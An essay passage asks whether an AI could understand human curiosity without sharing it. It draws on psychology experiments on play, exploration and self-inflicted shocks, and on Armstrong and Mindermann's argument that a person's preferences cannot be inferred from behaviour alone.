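Some experimental evidence suggests that doing something oneself helps one recognise it in others. In *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception* (2006), Casile and Giese asked participants to recognise different ways of walking from moving points of light. The participants then put on blindfolds and learned an unusual coordinated upper-body movement, guided only by spoken instructions and touch. The movement matched one of the patterns in the test. When they retook the test, they were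 better at recognising that movement in particular, although they hadn't seen it during training. Those who performed it more accurately also tended to recognise it better.

Bläsing and Sauzet tried something similar with movements that had no outside goal. Nineteen sports students each invented a short dance-like sequence while blindfolded. Two to three weeks later, they watched clips that showed movements only as points of light, and said whether and how they knew each one. They correctly classified 86% of the clips of sequences they had invented, although they had never seen themselves perform them. But they also got 82% right for movements they had only watched other people perform, so they usually didn't need to have made a movement to recognise it.

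Research on people who have never been able to make certain movements suggests that experience of making a movement helps people recognise it when visual information is limited. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without fully formed arms. When an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, they needed no more of the video to recognise them than 27 other people did. But when the films showed only points of light, the seven with typical or nearly typical legs had a median score of 10 out of 20 for arm actions, compared with 14 for the other participants. For actions that didn't depend on the arms, their median was 18, compared with 17.

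These people could recognise a movement in a clear film without having experienced it, but experience seems to help when there are few clues. If motives work the same way, an AI that had never been curious might understand the woman well on ordinary evenings and do worse when it had little information. This is a guess by analogy, since none of these experiments tested motives.

Recognising a movement is also different from understanding why someone makes it. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2016) argue in *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* that the brain processes we use to plan our own movements help us judge what other people are trying to do. But those processes don't represent anyone's intentions, so they can't amount to such a judgement by themselves. Casile and Giese's participants learned to recognise an odd way of moving, but they didn't learn what might make someone want to move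 that way.

Practice can nevertheless change how things seem to an observer, which is closer to what the view requires. Sinigaglia and Butterfill (2015), in *On a Puzzle about Relations between Thought, Experience and the Motoric*, discuss experiments with pairs of tones that people can hear as either rising or falling. The direction in which expert pianists pressed piano keys affected whether they heard the tones as rising or falling. The same happened when they only watched someone else press the keys. Similarly, someone who often explores new streets may come to see an unfamiliar lane as inviting, while the route planner registers only its length.

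### What an AI would have to have

Requiring the AI to have the woman's motive at the time would be too demanding, because her friend can understand why she turned even on an evening when he is exhausted and wants only to get home. Simulation theorists would require only that the AI be able to imitate her motive temporarily.

The route planner can do something like this. It could copy the woman's weight for novelty, plan a walk with its usual program, and then set the weight back to zero. Whether this counts as simulation depends on how simulation is defined. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana. A friend pictures the banana by reusing his visual system. Rosanna, who is extraordinarily good at reasoning, works out the same image from her detailed knowledge of vision. Susan Hurley defined simulation as the reuse of a mental mechanism, so by her definition the friend is simulating Lisa's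 experience and Rosanna isn't. Goldman objected that reuse isn't enough, because someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge also reuses his visual system but isn't simulating what Lisa sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore adopts a definition that requires both reuse and resemblance.

By this definition, the planner may be simulating how the woman plans, because it reuses its own planning program. But it learned how much weight she gives to novelty from records of her walks, and it has no mechanism of its own that makes new places attractive. It is therefore in Rosanna's position when it comes to the woman's want. This matters little if the woman is running for a bus, but when she turns into the lane for its own sake, there is almost nothing to understand except the want.

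An agent with a built-in novelty reward is a better candidate, because it does have such a mechanism and could run it off-line to imagine what would attract her. Its attraction might fade as a place became familiar, as hers does, but without the agent feeling anything. Heal argues that the underlying mechanism shouldn't matter, because our imagined decisions would still seem to simulate real ones if they came from something like a spare mind that worked on the same principles as our own. If Heal is right, an AI could perhaps simulate curiosity without a brain like ours, as long as its novelty reward worked on the same principles as our curiosity.

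But a simple novelty reward doesn't work on the same principles as the woman's curiosity. Neither a hearse nor a description of what is in the lane would deter the agent. It could explore new streets alongside her for years and still have no idea why she stopped at the entrance one evening. To play the same role as her curiosity, its reward would have to interact with something like tact, fear and embarrassment. An AI with all of these would share many human motives, or at least have close counterparts to them.

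### Anthropologists and unfamiliar practices

Anthropologists seem to understand people whose outlook they don't share. The philosopher Peter Winch's *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) discusses E. E. Evans-Pritchard's research on the Azande of central Africa, who attributed many misfortunes to witchcraft. To find out who was responsible, or whether a plan was safe, they gave a chicken poison while asking an oracle a question, and took the answer from whether the chicken died. Winch argues that we misunderstand this practice if we treat it as a failed attempt at science. He says we have to learn its place in Zande life and what counts as a mistake by its users' standards.

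Evans-Pritchard learned a great deal about the Azande's practices without coming to believe in witches. This suggests that he understood the Azande by learning the rules of those practices, not by having the same thoughts. Winch's example of a medieval knight raises a similar problem, because a modern reader can't simply imagine being the knight without bringing modern assumptions with her. Gordon also accepts that starting from a shared world works less well between distant cultures and requires extensive corrections.

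Simulation theorists can reply that observers use information about a culture to work out what to imagine, and still have to imagine it. Evans-Pritchard also did more than learn rules. He kept a supply of the poison, ran his household by the oracle's answers, and found this as satisfactory as any other way of managing his affairs. Winch himself thought that birth, death and sexual relations are central to every human society and give an outsider somewhere to start in understanding it.

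This reply is fairly convincing. Evans-Pritchard didn't believe in witches, but he knew what it was like to fear for his safety and wonder whom to trust. The Azande are therefore a good test of whether we can understand people with very different beliefs, but a poor one for whether we can understand a motive when we have nothing like it.

### Misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people

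Differences in how people experience the world may provide a better test. Psychologists have often described autistic people as having trouble working out what others think. Simulation theorists offered an explanation of this, and the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry links it to autistic children's lack of spontaneous pretend play. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that this picture is one-sided, because when people who experience the world very differently meet, both have trouble understanding each other. He calls this the *double empathy problem*. Non-autistic people misread autistic people too, but they are the majority, so people tend to blame the autistic person.

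If Milton is right, simulation theory can naturally explain why the two people misunderstand each other. Each uses their own mind as a model of the other's, and the model is poor in both directions. But the theory-based account can explain this too, because each person could have built their theory mainly by observing people like themselves.

The experimental evidence for the double empathy problem is mixed. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people preserved about as much detail as chains of non-autistic people, and chains with both groups lost more. But a larger 2025 study, with 311 participants, found no such difference. Retelling a story accurately also doesn't require understanding anyone's motives.

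*Stimming* is closer to the acts that this view is about. It means making repetitive movements, such as rocking or hand-flapping, that can look pointless to non-autistic people. Steven Kapp and colleagues (2019) interviewed 32 autistic adults about it, and many said that stimming soothed them or helped them express strong emotions. A non-autistic person who hears this may understand stimming much better, even if he has never wanted to flap his hands.

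Suppose a man comes to understand stimming by hearing someone explain it. People who think motives don't have to be shared can say that he learned from testimony. Those who think they must be shared can reply that he taps his foot when he is nervous, so he already had a similar motive to compare it with. To settle this, we would need a listener who has never done anything of the kind, and such a person would be hard to find. An AI without any human wants could be that listener. If it heard the same explanation and could then say when an unfamiliar kind of stimming would soothe someone and what would make them stop, it would pass our usual tests of whether a person has understood. Anyone who still denied that it understood would have to say what else understanding requires.

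## Experiments on people who explore and play with nothing to gain

The woman in the lane is imaginary, so nobody can find out whether she had a goal. But psychologists can put real people in situations where playing or exploring gains them nothing, and look for patterns in what they do. A hidden goal should produce a pattern, because people who want something tend to act in ways that get it. Behaviour that varied without a pattern would be harder to reconcile with the view that every deliberate act has a goal.

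### Children who make an easy task harder

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from one room and stickers from another. The pencils were in a cup on a low desk and on the wall, where some were so high that a child had to jump for them. The stickers were in a box at the centre of a spiral path of dots and tape on the carpet. Each child did one task to help the experimenter, who said she needed the pencil or stickers, and the other as a game.

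When they were helping, 31 of the 38 children (82%) fetched the object the easy way. When they were playing, 25 of them (66%) did something that took unnecessary effort, such as jumping for a pencil or following the spiral. The difference was largest with the stickers, where all 19 helpers went straight to the box and 12 of the 19 players didn't. With the pencils, 13 of the 19 players chose one on the wall, but so did 7 of the 19 helpers, and that difference could be due to chance.

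The players weren't acting haphazardly. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral, and the other strayed for only a few steps before completing two full laps. Some children made the game harder. Six went round the spiral twice, and one walked it backwards. Another went round five times, and at one point picked up the stickers, put them back in the box and set off again.

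Chu and Schulz call this *conditionally rational* play. The child needlessly makes a task harder, but then does the harder task efficiently. The man who steps only on dark paving stones may be doing the same if he takes the shortest route to the station that they allow.

Chu and Schulz tested whether the children took the long way because they hadn't noticed the short one. They ran a search task twice, each time with 40 four- and five-year-olds. The children looked for a ball that could be in a single drawer or in one of twelve others, or for a musical button that could be on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. At first they needed the ball or the music to make another toy work, so they had a reason to be quick. If the ball is equally likely to be in either place, a child will open an average of 4.25 drawers when starting with the single drawer and 9.75 when starting with the twelve.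 The experimenter then suggested hide-and-seek and let the children choose which set to play with.

When they needed the object, 23% of the children in the first run and 25% in the second started with the larger set. In hide-and-seek, 60% and 75% did. The 60% could be chance, but the 75% is too high to be chance. Before the children started looking, the experimenter asked them which set would be easier if they "really wanted" to find the object. Of those who had chosen the larger set, 15 of 24 in the first run and 21 of 30 in the second said the smaller one. Many of these children therefore knew they were making the task harder.

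Most of the 29 three-year-olds in the second run also chose the larger set, but 59% of them started there even when they needed the object, and only 41% could say which set was easier. They may not have understood the difference, or they may have treated everything as a game. Still, of the 22 children of all ages who chose the eight-button toy and didn't find the music on their first press, 18 pressed the buttons in order around the circle.

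Children also seem to recognise play by its wasted effort. Chu and Schulz showed 24 children, aged three to six, three pairs of characters and asked which one in each pair was playing. In one pair, one character pressed a single button to take a lift to the fourteenth floor, and the other pressed fifteen. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character every time, and nine chose it in two of the three pairs. But the experimenter had told them that one character in each pair was playing, and the inefficient ones were more eye-catching, so this is weaker evidence than what the children did themselves.

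The main weakness of the study is that the experimenter used the word "play", so the children may have been showing that they knew what a game was, or trying to please her. The researchers also laid out the spiral and hung up the pencils, which made some games more obvious than others. Chu and Schulz reply that the children ignored the spiral when they were helping, and that nobody told them what rules to adopt. They suspect that children told to do anything they liked would have invented stranger games, which would have been harder to score.

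It is unclear what the children got out of the extra effort. They can't simply enjoy effort, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. Curiosity is a poor explanation for the fifth lap of a spiral, because there was presumably little left to discover by then. Chu and Schulz suggest that children enjoy choosing the effort and rewards for themselves, and that inventing problems helps people come up with new ideas. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

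### The noisy TV problem

Curiosity is easier to test when exploring always leads to something new but never to anything useful. Designers of curious programs came across such a case by accident. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the original curious agents of the early 1990s received an intrinsic reward whenever they made a wrong prediction. This should send an agent to places it doesn't yet understand, but it will also attract the agent to anything random. This is called the *noisy TV problem*, after the example of a television showing static, where the next picture stays unpredictable however long the agent watches.

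An early remedy was to reward improvement instead, as with Schmidhuber's agent and its light. Such an agent would soon stop watching static. Other designers made agents that ignore whatever they can't affect, which works for static but not for a television the agent can control with a remote. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a test in which a TV in a virtual maze changed channel at random when the agent acted.

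The problem can badly impair learning. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a grid world where half of the squares behave predictably and half show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent rewarded for its errors had an average error of 7.1 on the predictable squares, compared with 2.3 for an agent that moved at random. The agent rewarded for errors had presumably spent most of its time on the random squares. Rewarding improvement instead reduced the error to 2.9, still slightly worse than moving at random.

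### People in a maze with a useless region

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a version of the noisy TV problem for people. Participants moved through a maze of 61 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each picture. Six pictures formed a path towards the goals, and two were traps that set people back. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led into a region of 50 pictures that contained no goals. Under each of these pictures, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path. People could therefore wander there forever, often seeing a different picture, without getting closer to a goal.

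The researchers told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. But they rigged the maze so that each person would reach the same goal every time. The chance of reaching either of the others at the last step was about one in a hundred million. Of the 57 people whose data they analysed, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

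The random region separates three motives that would otherwise look much the same:

- **Novelty** depends on how rarely someone has seen a picture. Its formula is −log(*share of all visits so far that were to this picture*).
- **Surprise** depends on how unlikely a picture was, given the last picture and the disk the person clicked. Its formula is −log(*probability of this picture after that click*).
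- **Information gain** depends on how much seeing a picture changes someone's estimates of where the disks lead.

Suppose someone has looked at pictures 200 times in all, including 20 times at the fourth picture on the path and twice at each of the 50 random pictures. Using natural logarithms, a random picture has a novelty of −log(2/200), or about 4.6, while the fourth picture has a novelty of about 2.3. If the person stays in the random region, each picture there will make up only a small share of what they see, so its novelty will remain high. The bonus in the lane example instead depended on the number of visits and shrank towards zero.

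Once the person has learned that all 50 pictures are equally likely, each picture's surprise stays at −log(1/50), or about 3.9, however often they click. A disk that always leads to the same picture has a surprise of zero, so a rarely used path can be novel without being surprising. The information gain in the random region shrinks towards zero, because another random picture hardly changes what the person believes about the maze. Someone seeking information should therefore lose interest in the region, but someone seeking novelty or surprise should keep going back.

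People kept going back to the region even though it led nowhere. Those who had found only the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, but they searched there for about as long in later rounds as in earlier ones. An ideal information-seeker would have worked out that the region led nowhere and explored it less. People who had found better goals spent less time there.

The 17 people with the 4-franc goal had nothing left to win, much like the woman on her last evening before moving, when a shortcut would be worth nothing to her. An agent that only calculated would have gone straight back to the goal, unless it was looking for a quicker way there. But some of them spent a fair amount of time in the random region.

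They may have explored even more than the published figures suggest. The researchers excluded four people who took more than three times as many clicks as their group's average, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had the 4-franc goal. If those three were exploring on purpose, the researchers removed some of the clearest examples of the behaviour they were studying.

Participants don't seem to have wandered because they were lost. After the experiment, the researchers asked them to draw how the pictures were connected. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goals, and at least 75% got each individual link right.

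The researchers then compared four models of the participants' choices, which differed only in whether they included an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or information gain, or no intrinsic reward. The novelty model predicted choices best, both overall and in each of the three payment groups, and the information gain model came second overall. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

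These results are good evidence that something like a taste for novelty drew people into the region, but we should be careful about applying them to the lane, because the participants had a task and clicking on a disk takes less effort than walking down a street. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether people explore the same way when there is no reward to find. They compare the people with the 4-franc goal to social media users who keep scrolling for new videos when they have better things to do.

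### People who give themselves electric shocks

The people in the maze risked only a little time. In other experiments, people have paid for their exploring with pain.

In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) left students alone in a bare room for 15 minutes and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students could also press a button for an electric shock, which they had already felt once. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button. One man gave himself 190 shocks. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred the shock.

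This conclusion was probably too strong. *Is thinking really aversive?* points out that 57% of the students never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice, so nearly all of them spent most of the 15 minutes just thinking. People may also press a button for reasons unrelated to escaping their thoughts.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, tested whether people shock themselves only to escape from thinking. If so, they should choose the mildest shock that distracts them. In the first of four experiments, participants could choose a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Sixty-two of 70 people shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind. In the third experiment, one button did nothing, but 30 of 34 people still gave themselves shocks. They pressed the button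 for a mild shock more often than the one for a strong shock, so they weren't indifferent to pain.

In the fourth experiment, some participants got help thinking of pleasant things, others got help thinking of unpleasant things, and the rest got no help. The proportion who shocked themselves didn't differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers recorded the timing, people pressed the buttons most often in the first few minutes, before they had much time to get bored. Many participants in the research said they had been curious about the shocks.

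Eder and colleagues also report that fewer people shocked themselves when they had tried every shock beforehand, as we would expect if they were curious. This evidence is weak, because the proportion fell from 62 of 70 people in the first experiment to 47 of 59 in the second, and an ordinary comparison of the two groups doesn't rule out chance. The test result they report matches a calculation that treats the first percentage as exact. People may also have pressed the button because, in an otherwise empty room, it seemed like an invitation to press it.

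The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan that gives clearer evidence of curiosity. They gave 54 students ten prank pens to click while the students waited for what they thought was the real study. Some students knew from coloured stickers which five pens would give a shock, and clicked about three pens on average. Others knew only that some pens would give a shock, and clicked about five. In a related experiment with pictures of unpleasant insects, people who first predicted how they would feel clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier overall.

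People will also risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed people magic tricks and offered them gambles with stated odds. If they won, they might learn how the trick worked, and if they lost, they could expect a shock after the experiment. People accepted fewer gambles when a shock was more likely, but more when they were more curious about the trick. In a second experiment, the researchers found no sign that curiosity made people underestimate the risk. Hungry people gambled for food in a similar way. Activity in the striatum, a brain area involved in reward, increased when people accepted either kind of gamble.

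In these experiments, curiosity behaves rather like an appetite. It can outweigh a known drawback and lead people to do something that makes them feel worse, but it is still a want.

### Giving people the same choice twice

Some of what people do while exploring may not come from wanting anything. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that people who choose between two gambles of similar value reverse about a quarter of their choices when they face the same pair again. When one gamble is plainly better, they are inconsistent only about 2% to 5% of the time, so pressing the wrong key isn't the only cause of the reversals.

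Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, used repeated choices to study exploration. Their participants played games with two on-screen slot machines, one of which paid more on average. In each game, the researchers dictated the first four plays, so everyone had some information about both machines. Participants then had either one free choice or six. Trying the machine that looks worse makes more sense with six choices left, because participants have time to use what they learn. Earlier studies had found that people's choices become more variable when they have more choices left.

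Wang and Wilson gave participants each game twice, several minutes apart, with the same four opening plays and the same payouts, without telling them that games were repeated. They tested 80 people and excluded 15 whose performance wasn't clearly better than chance. They analysed the first free choices of the remaining 65, who had played an average of about 65 repeated pairs.

If a person's choice depends only on what the game shows them, they should make the same choice both times. Now suppose instead that chance decides afresh each time whether they choose the machine that has paid less so far, with probability *p*. They will be inconsistent if they choose the worse-looking machine first and the better-looking one second, or the other way round. The probability of this is

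*p*(inconsistent) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If someone chooses the worse-looking machine 20% of the time and does so by chance, we would expect about 32 of 100 pairs to be inconsistent (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). We would expect none if the game determined their choices.

The calculation has to treat easy and hard games separately. Suppose that in half of the games the payouts are close and a person chooses the worse-looking machine 40% of the time. In the other half, the difference is obvious and they never choose it. Their overall rate is 20%, which would predict inconsistent choices in 32% of pairs if all games were treated alike. But chance would make them inconsistent in 48% of the close pairs and none of the obvious ones, which averages 24%. Wang and Wilson therefore calculated the expected figure for each kind of game before averaging.

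People contradicted themselves less often than they would have by chance, but too often for the game alone to explain their choices. Wang and Wilson then fitted a model that accounted for the payouts, the information about each machine and any preference for the left or right. They estimated that up to 86% of the remaining variability may be random, and that about 14% came from something in the game that affected people the same way both times. For example, a person might give extra weight to the most recent payout.

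Both figures are uncertain. The 14% could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 29%. When Wang and Wilson tried their method on simulated players, it also underestimated the size of the repeatable part by about a third. If it did the same with the real players, the repeatable share would be about a quarter.

The 86% is an upper limit because it includes everything that differed between the two occasions. People may have been looking at a different part of the screen, fidgeting, or remembering an earlier game. They may even have had a reason the second time that they didn't have the first. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids her favourite restaurant because she sees an ex going in. If the ex were there on one evening and not on another, a test that included only the two restaurants would count her change of mind as random.

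Both kinds of variability increased by about the same proportion when people had six choices left. This may be because people gave less weight to the payouts they had already seen, which would let every other influence on their choices matter more. This would be useful in the same way as an occasional random turn on the way home. Sanborn and colleagues similarly argue that randomness helps the mind consider alternatives it would otherwise miss.

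### Goals, drives and noise

The three main studies point to different sources of apparently pointless behaviour. The children's play best supports the view that deliberate acts have goals. A child on the spiral wants to reach the stickers *by that path*. An observer who knows this can predict nearly every step, while one who knows only that she wants stickers will think she is bad at getting them. But her goal doesn't explain why she chose that path, or why she went round five times instead of four. She may have picked the number for no reason, as a shopper picks one of two identical cans, and then had a reason for every step that followed.

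The maze also supports the goal view, but it points to a drive, not a goal that people set for themselves. Davidson's account requires only that people wanted to see new pictures and believed that clicking would show them some. Raz's view requires that they saw something good in doing so, which is less clear, and nobody asked them. The maze gives limited support to the view that understanding a motive doesn't require sharing it. A fairly simple program with a novelty reward predicted people's clicks much better than chance, and we have no reason to think it was curious in the way they were. Someone who thinks that understanding a motive does require sharing it can accept this result and say that the program predicted the clicks without understanding why people made them.

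Wang and Wilson's study gives some support to the view that deliberate acts can lack reasons. Their participants wanted points and may have had a reason to vary their choices. But if chance settled a particular choice, nothing the person wanted explains why they chose the left machine this time and the right one last time. Still, randomness is not the same as lacking a reason. Someone can choose the left machine every time out of habit, without a reason, and the diner who avoids her ex has a good reason for choosing inconsistently.

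A drive and noise can also work together, which may explain why the woman turned into the lane after passing it hundreds of times. Suppose her curiosity was always mild and gave her a one in 300 chance of turning in each time she passed. She would then walk past 299 times on average before she did, and nothing would have to change on the evening she turned in, as it would under the simple novelty bonus. Her curiosity would explain why she might turn in at all, but she could still be right that she had no reason to do it on that particular evening.

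## Whether behaviour alone can show why someone acted

The experimenters could separate some motives because they controlled what people faced, such as a maze with a useless region or the same game twice. If an AI learned what the woman would do at the corner in every possible situation, including in the rain, with a hearse at the entrance, and on her last evening before moving, it could predict her perfectly. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it still couldn't work out what she wanted from her behaviour alone.

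### One policy, many explanations

A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy as the product of two things. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a *planner* turns those scores into behaviour, with all the person's mistakes and biases. In symbols,

p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

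A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the woman either likes or dislikes the lane, and her only choice is whether to turn into it or walk on. A planner is then a rule for what she does if she likes the lane and what she does if she dislikes it, so there are only four possible planners.

| Planner | If she likes the lane | If she dislikes the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | turns in | walks on |
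| Perverse | walks on | turns in |
| Always turns | turns in | turns in |
| Never turns | walks on | walks on |

Four planners and two possible wants make eight explanations. If she turns into the lane, four of them fit what she did. She may be sensible and like the lane, or perverse and dislike it, or she may always turn and either like the lane or dislike it. She likes the lane in two of the four and dislikes it in the other two, so her turn is no evidence that she likes it unless the observer already thinks some planners are more likely than others.

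Watching someone for longer isn't enough to show why they acted. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is. They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add no information.

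Some uncertainty about a reward function is harmless. If we halve all the woman's scores or add the same amount to each, she still prefers the same things. But when we don't know what kinds of mistakes she makes, we can't tell whether the lane was the best part of her evening or the worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three trivial ways to split any policy into a planner and a reward function.

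| Score for what she does | Score for anything else | Planner | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ignores the scores and produces her behaviour | she does everything for no reason |
| 1 | 0 | takes the action with the highest score | she does everything for its own sake |
| −1 | 0 | takes the action with the lowest score | she does everything against her wishes |

Depending on the split, turning into the lane scores 0, 1 or −1 on the evening she does it, and walking on gets the same score on every earlier evening. Each split also covers everything else she does. If she runs for a bus, she doesn't care about catching it under the split that scores her actions 0, wants only to run under the one that scores them 1, and would rather have stood still under the one that scores them −1.

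The split in which she does everything for its own sake is an extreme case of inventing a want for every act. Requiring each want to predict other behaviour as well helps an observer who has seen only a few evenings, because a novelty bonus predicts what she will do at the next unfamiliar lane and a list of her past acts doesn't. But this requirement can't distinguish the novelty bonus from its exact reverse. Suppose she disliked new places as strongly as she likes them under the novelty bonus, enjoyed delays, and always took the option with the lowest total. She would still go down the first lane twice and a less inconvenient one four to six times.

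### Why it matters which explanation is right

An AI that only has to predict the woman can use any of these explanations, since they all predict the same behaviour. The choice between them matters when the AI acts on her behalf. Suppose it has to choose her route home, and one route is worth +1 to her and the other −1, but it doesn't know which is which. If it chooses wrongly, she ends up 2 points worse off than on the better route. If it tosses a coin, she ends up 1 point worse off on average, half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

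How we explain her behaviour also matters for identifying manipulation. Suppose a café in the lane pays the company behind her navigation app, and the app pesters her until she walks that way every night. If we assume she does everything for its own sake, the app has done nothing against her wishes, because whatever she does counts as what she wants. To say that the app overrode her wants, we need an explanation in which her wants stayed the same while her behaviour changed. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about manipulative advertising.

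### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a thing's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity* (K), the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument has two steps. Given any split, we can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. Therefore

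K(policy) ≤ K(any split that fits) + a small amount

Given a program for the policy, we can also produce each trivial split with a few more lines, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does". Therefore

K(trivial split) ≤ K(policy) + another small amount

Together, these mean that a trivial split is never much more complex than any other split that fits. Suppose the shortest program for a sensible account of the woman has 10,000 characters, and the two extra steps add 50 and 100. Each trivial split then needs at most 10,150 characters. If her policy also has a more direct program of 8,000 characters, each trivial split needs at most 8,100, which is at least 1,900 fewer than the sensible account.

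We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account from its reverse. We can turn an account in which she likes quiet streets into one in which she hates them just by putting a minus sign in front of the scores and having the planner undo it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the trivial ones. A sensible account has to say how far each of a person's choices falls short of what would be best for her. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and the same person may change her mind when the questions come in a different order. This suggests that the policy alone doesn't settle which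 behaviour is rational. The conjecture is plausible, but their main conclusion hardly depends on it, because even equal complexity would give us no reason to choose the sensible account.

A more serious limit is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is "0" and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but they acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. A language with short words for hunger, curiosity and other ordinary wants may be the right one for describing people, but anyone who chose it for that reason would be building in an assumption about what people want.

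Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each trivial split already has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three trivial splits. But it would still allow a mixed split in which she acts for no reason on dry evenings and does everything for its own sake on wet ones.

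Someone could still know why the woman turned. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone.

### The principle of charity

Davidson dealt with a similar problem in his work on language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. What the speaker says depends on both what the word means and what he believes he has seen. If he mistook the rabbit for a cat, "gavagai" could mean "cat". The linguist has to work out both the meaning and the belief from one utterance, much as an observer of the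 woman has to work out both her planner and her reward function from her behaviour.

Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The linguist assumes the speaker reasons logically and, at least in simple cases, believes what she would believe in his place. She can then take "gavagai" to mean "rabbit" and revise this if later evidence counts against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she could be wrong about any particular belief she attributes to him, but Davidson thinks she can't give up the principle, because all interpretation presupposes it. In a passage that Lander University (2005) quotes, Davidson applies the principle to behaviour as well as speech, and says we have to see others as "much like ourselves in point of overall coherence and correctness".

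If we assume that people are mostly sensible, we can reject the split on which the woman does everything against her wishes, and probably also the one on which she never wants anything. But we can't rule out the split on which she does everything for its own sake. On that split she never makes a mistake, because whatever she does is what she most wants. An observer who only tried to make people look as rational as possible would conclude that Sam was right to pour another glass of wine, since pouring it was what he wanted most. So the observer also needs an assumption about *which* things people tend to want. A charitable interpreter has one, because she relies on what she knows about the person's values and fills many of the gaps with her own outlook.

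An AI whose outlook is very different from ours can't fill the gaps in this way, but its designers could give it assumptions about what humans tend to want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that the AI would need some human assumptions about motives, but it doesn't require the AI to want the same things. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether an AI has to share a motive to understand it.

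Davidson accepts that several interpretations will always fit the evidence equally well. He compares this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the pattern is the same. The comparison works for halving all the woman's scores, but not for reversing them. Reversing the scores changes their order, while switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

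### What people assume about pointless movements

*Reasoning about 'irrational' actions* (Schachner and Carey, 2013) examines what people assume when they see an action with no obvious purpose. For the study, 128 American adults watched a cartoon character jump, move left and come back, then jump, move right and come back, and then repeat the first sequence.

Twenty-six of the viewers saw Tim in a scene with a yellow box on the left, a purple box on the right and a container of coloured balls above him, so he seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. All the viewers said Tim was moving intentionally. The researchers then asked what his intention was.

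All 26 people who saw the balls said he was sorting them, and none said he just meant to move that way. Of the 102 who saw no balls, 50 (49%) said the movements themselves were his goal, for example "to jump, and then slide". Another 33 suggested an outside goal, such as reaching for something they couldn't see, and some said he was dancing or exercising. Only two said he had no intention.

People's predictions fitted their earlier answers. Schachner and Carey showed everyone one more movement and asked whether they had expected it. Among those who had said only that the movements were the goal, 36 of 43 gave answers consistent with expecting the left-right pattern to continue. Only 2 of the 26 who saw the balls did, because the last ball was yellow and belonged in the left box, which broke the pattern.

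In a second experiment, Tim followed the same path while asleep, pushed by a machine. None of the 30 people who saw this said the movements were his goal, compared with 14 of 30 who saw him move by himself.

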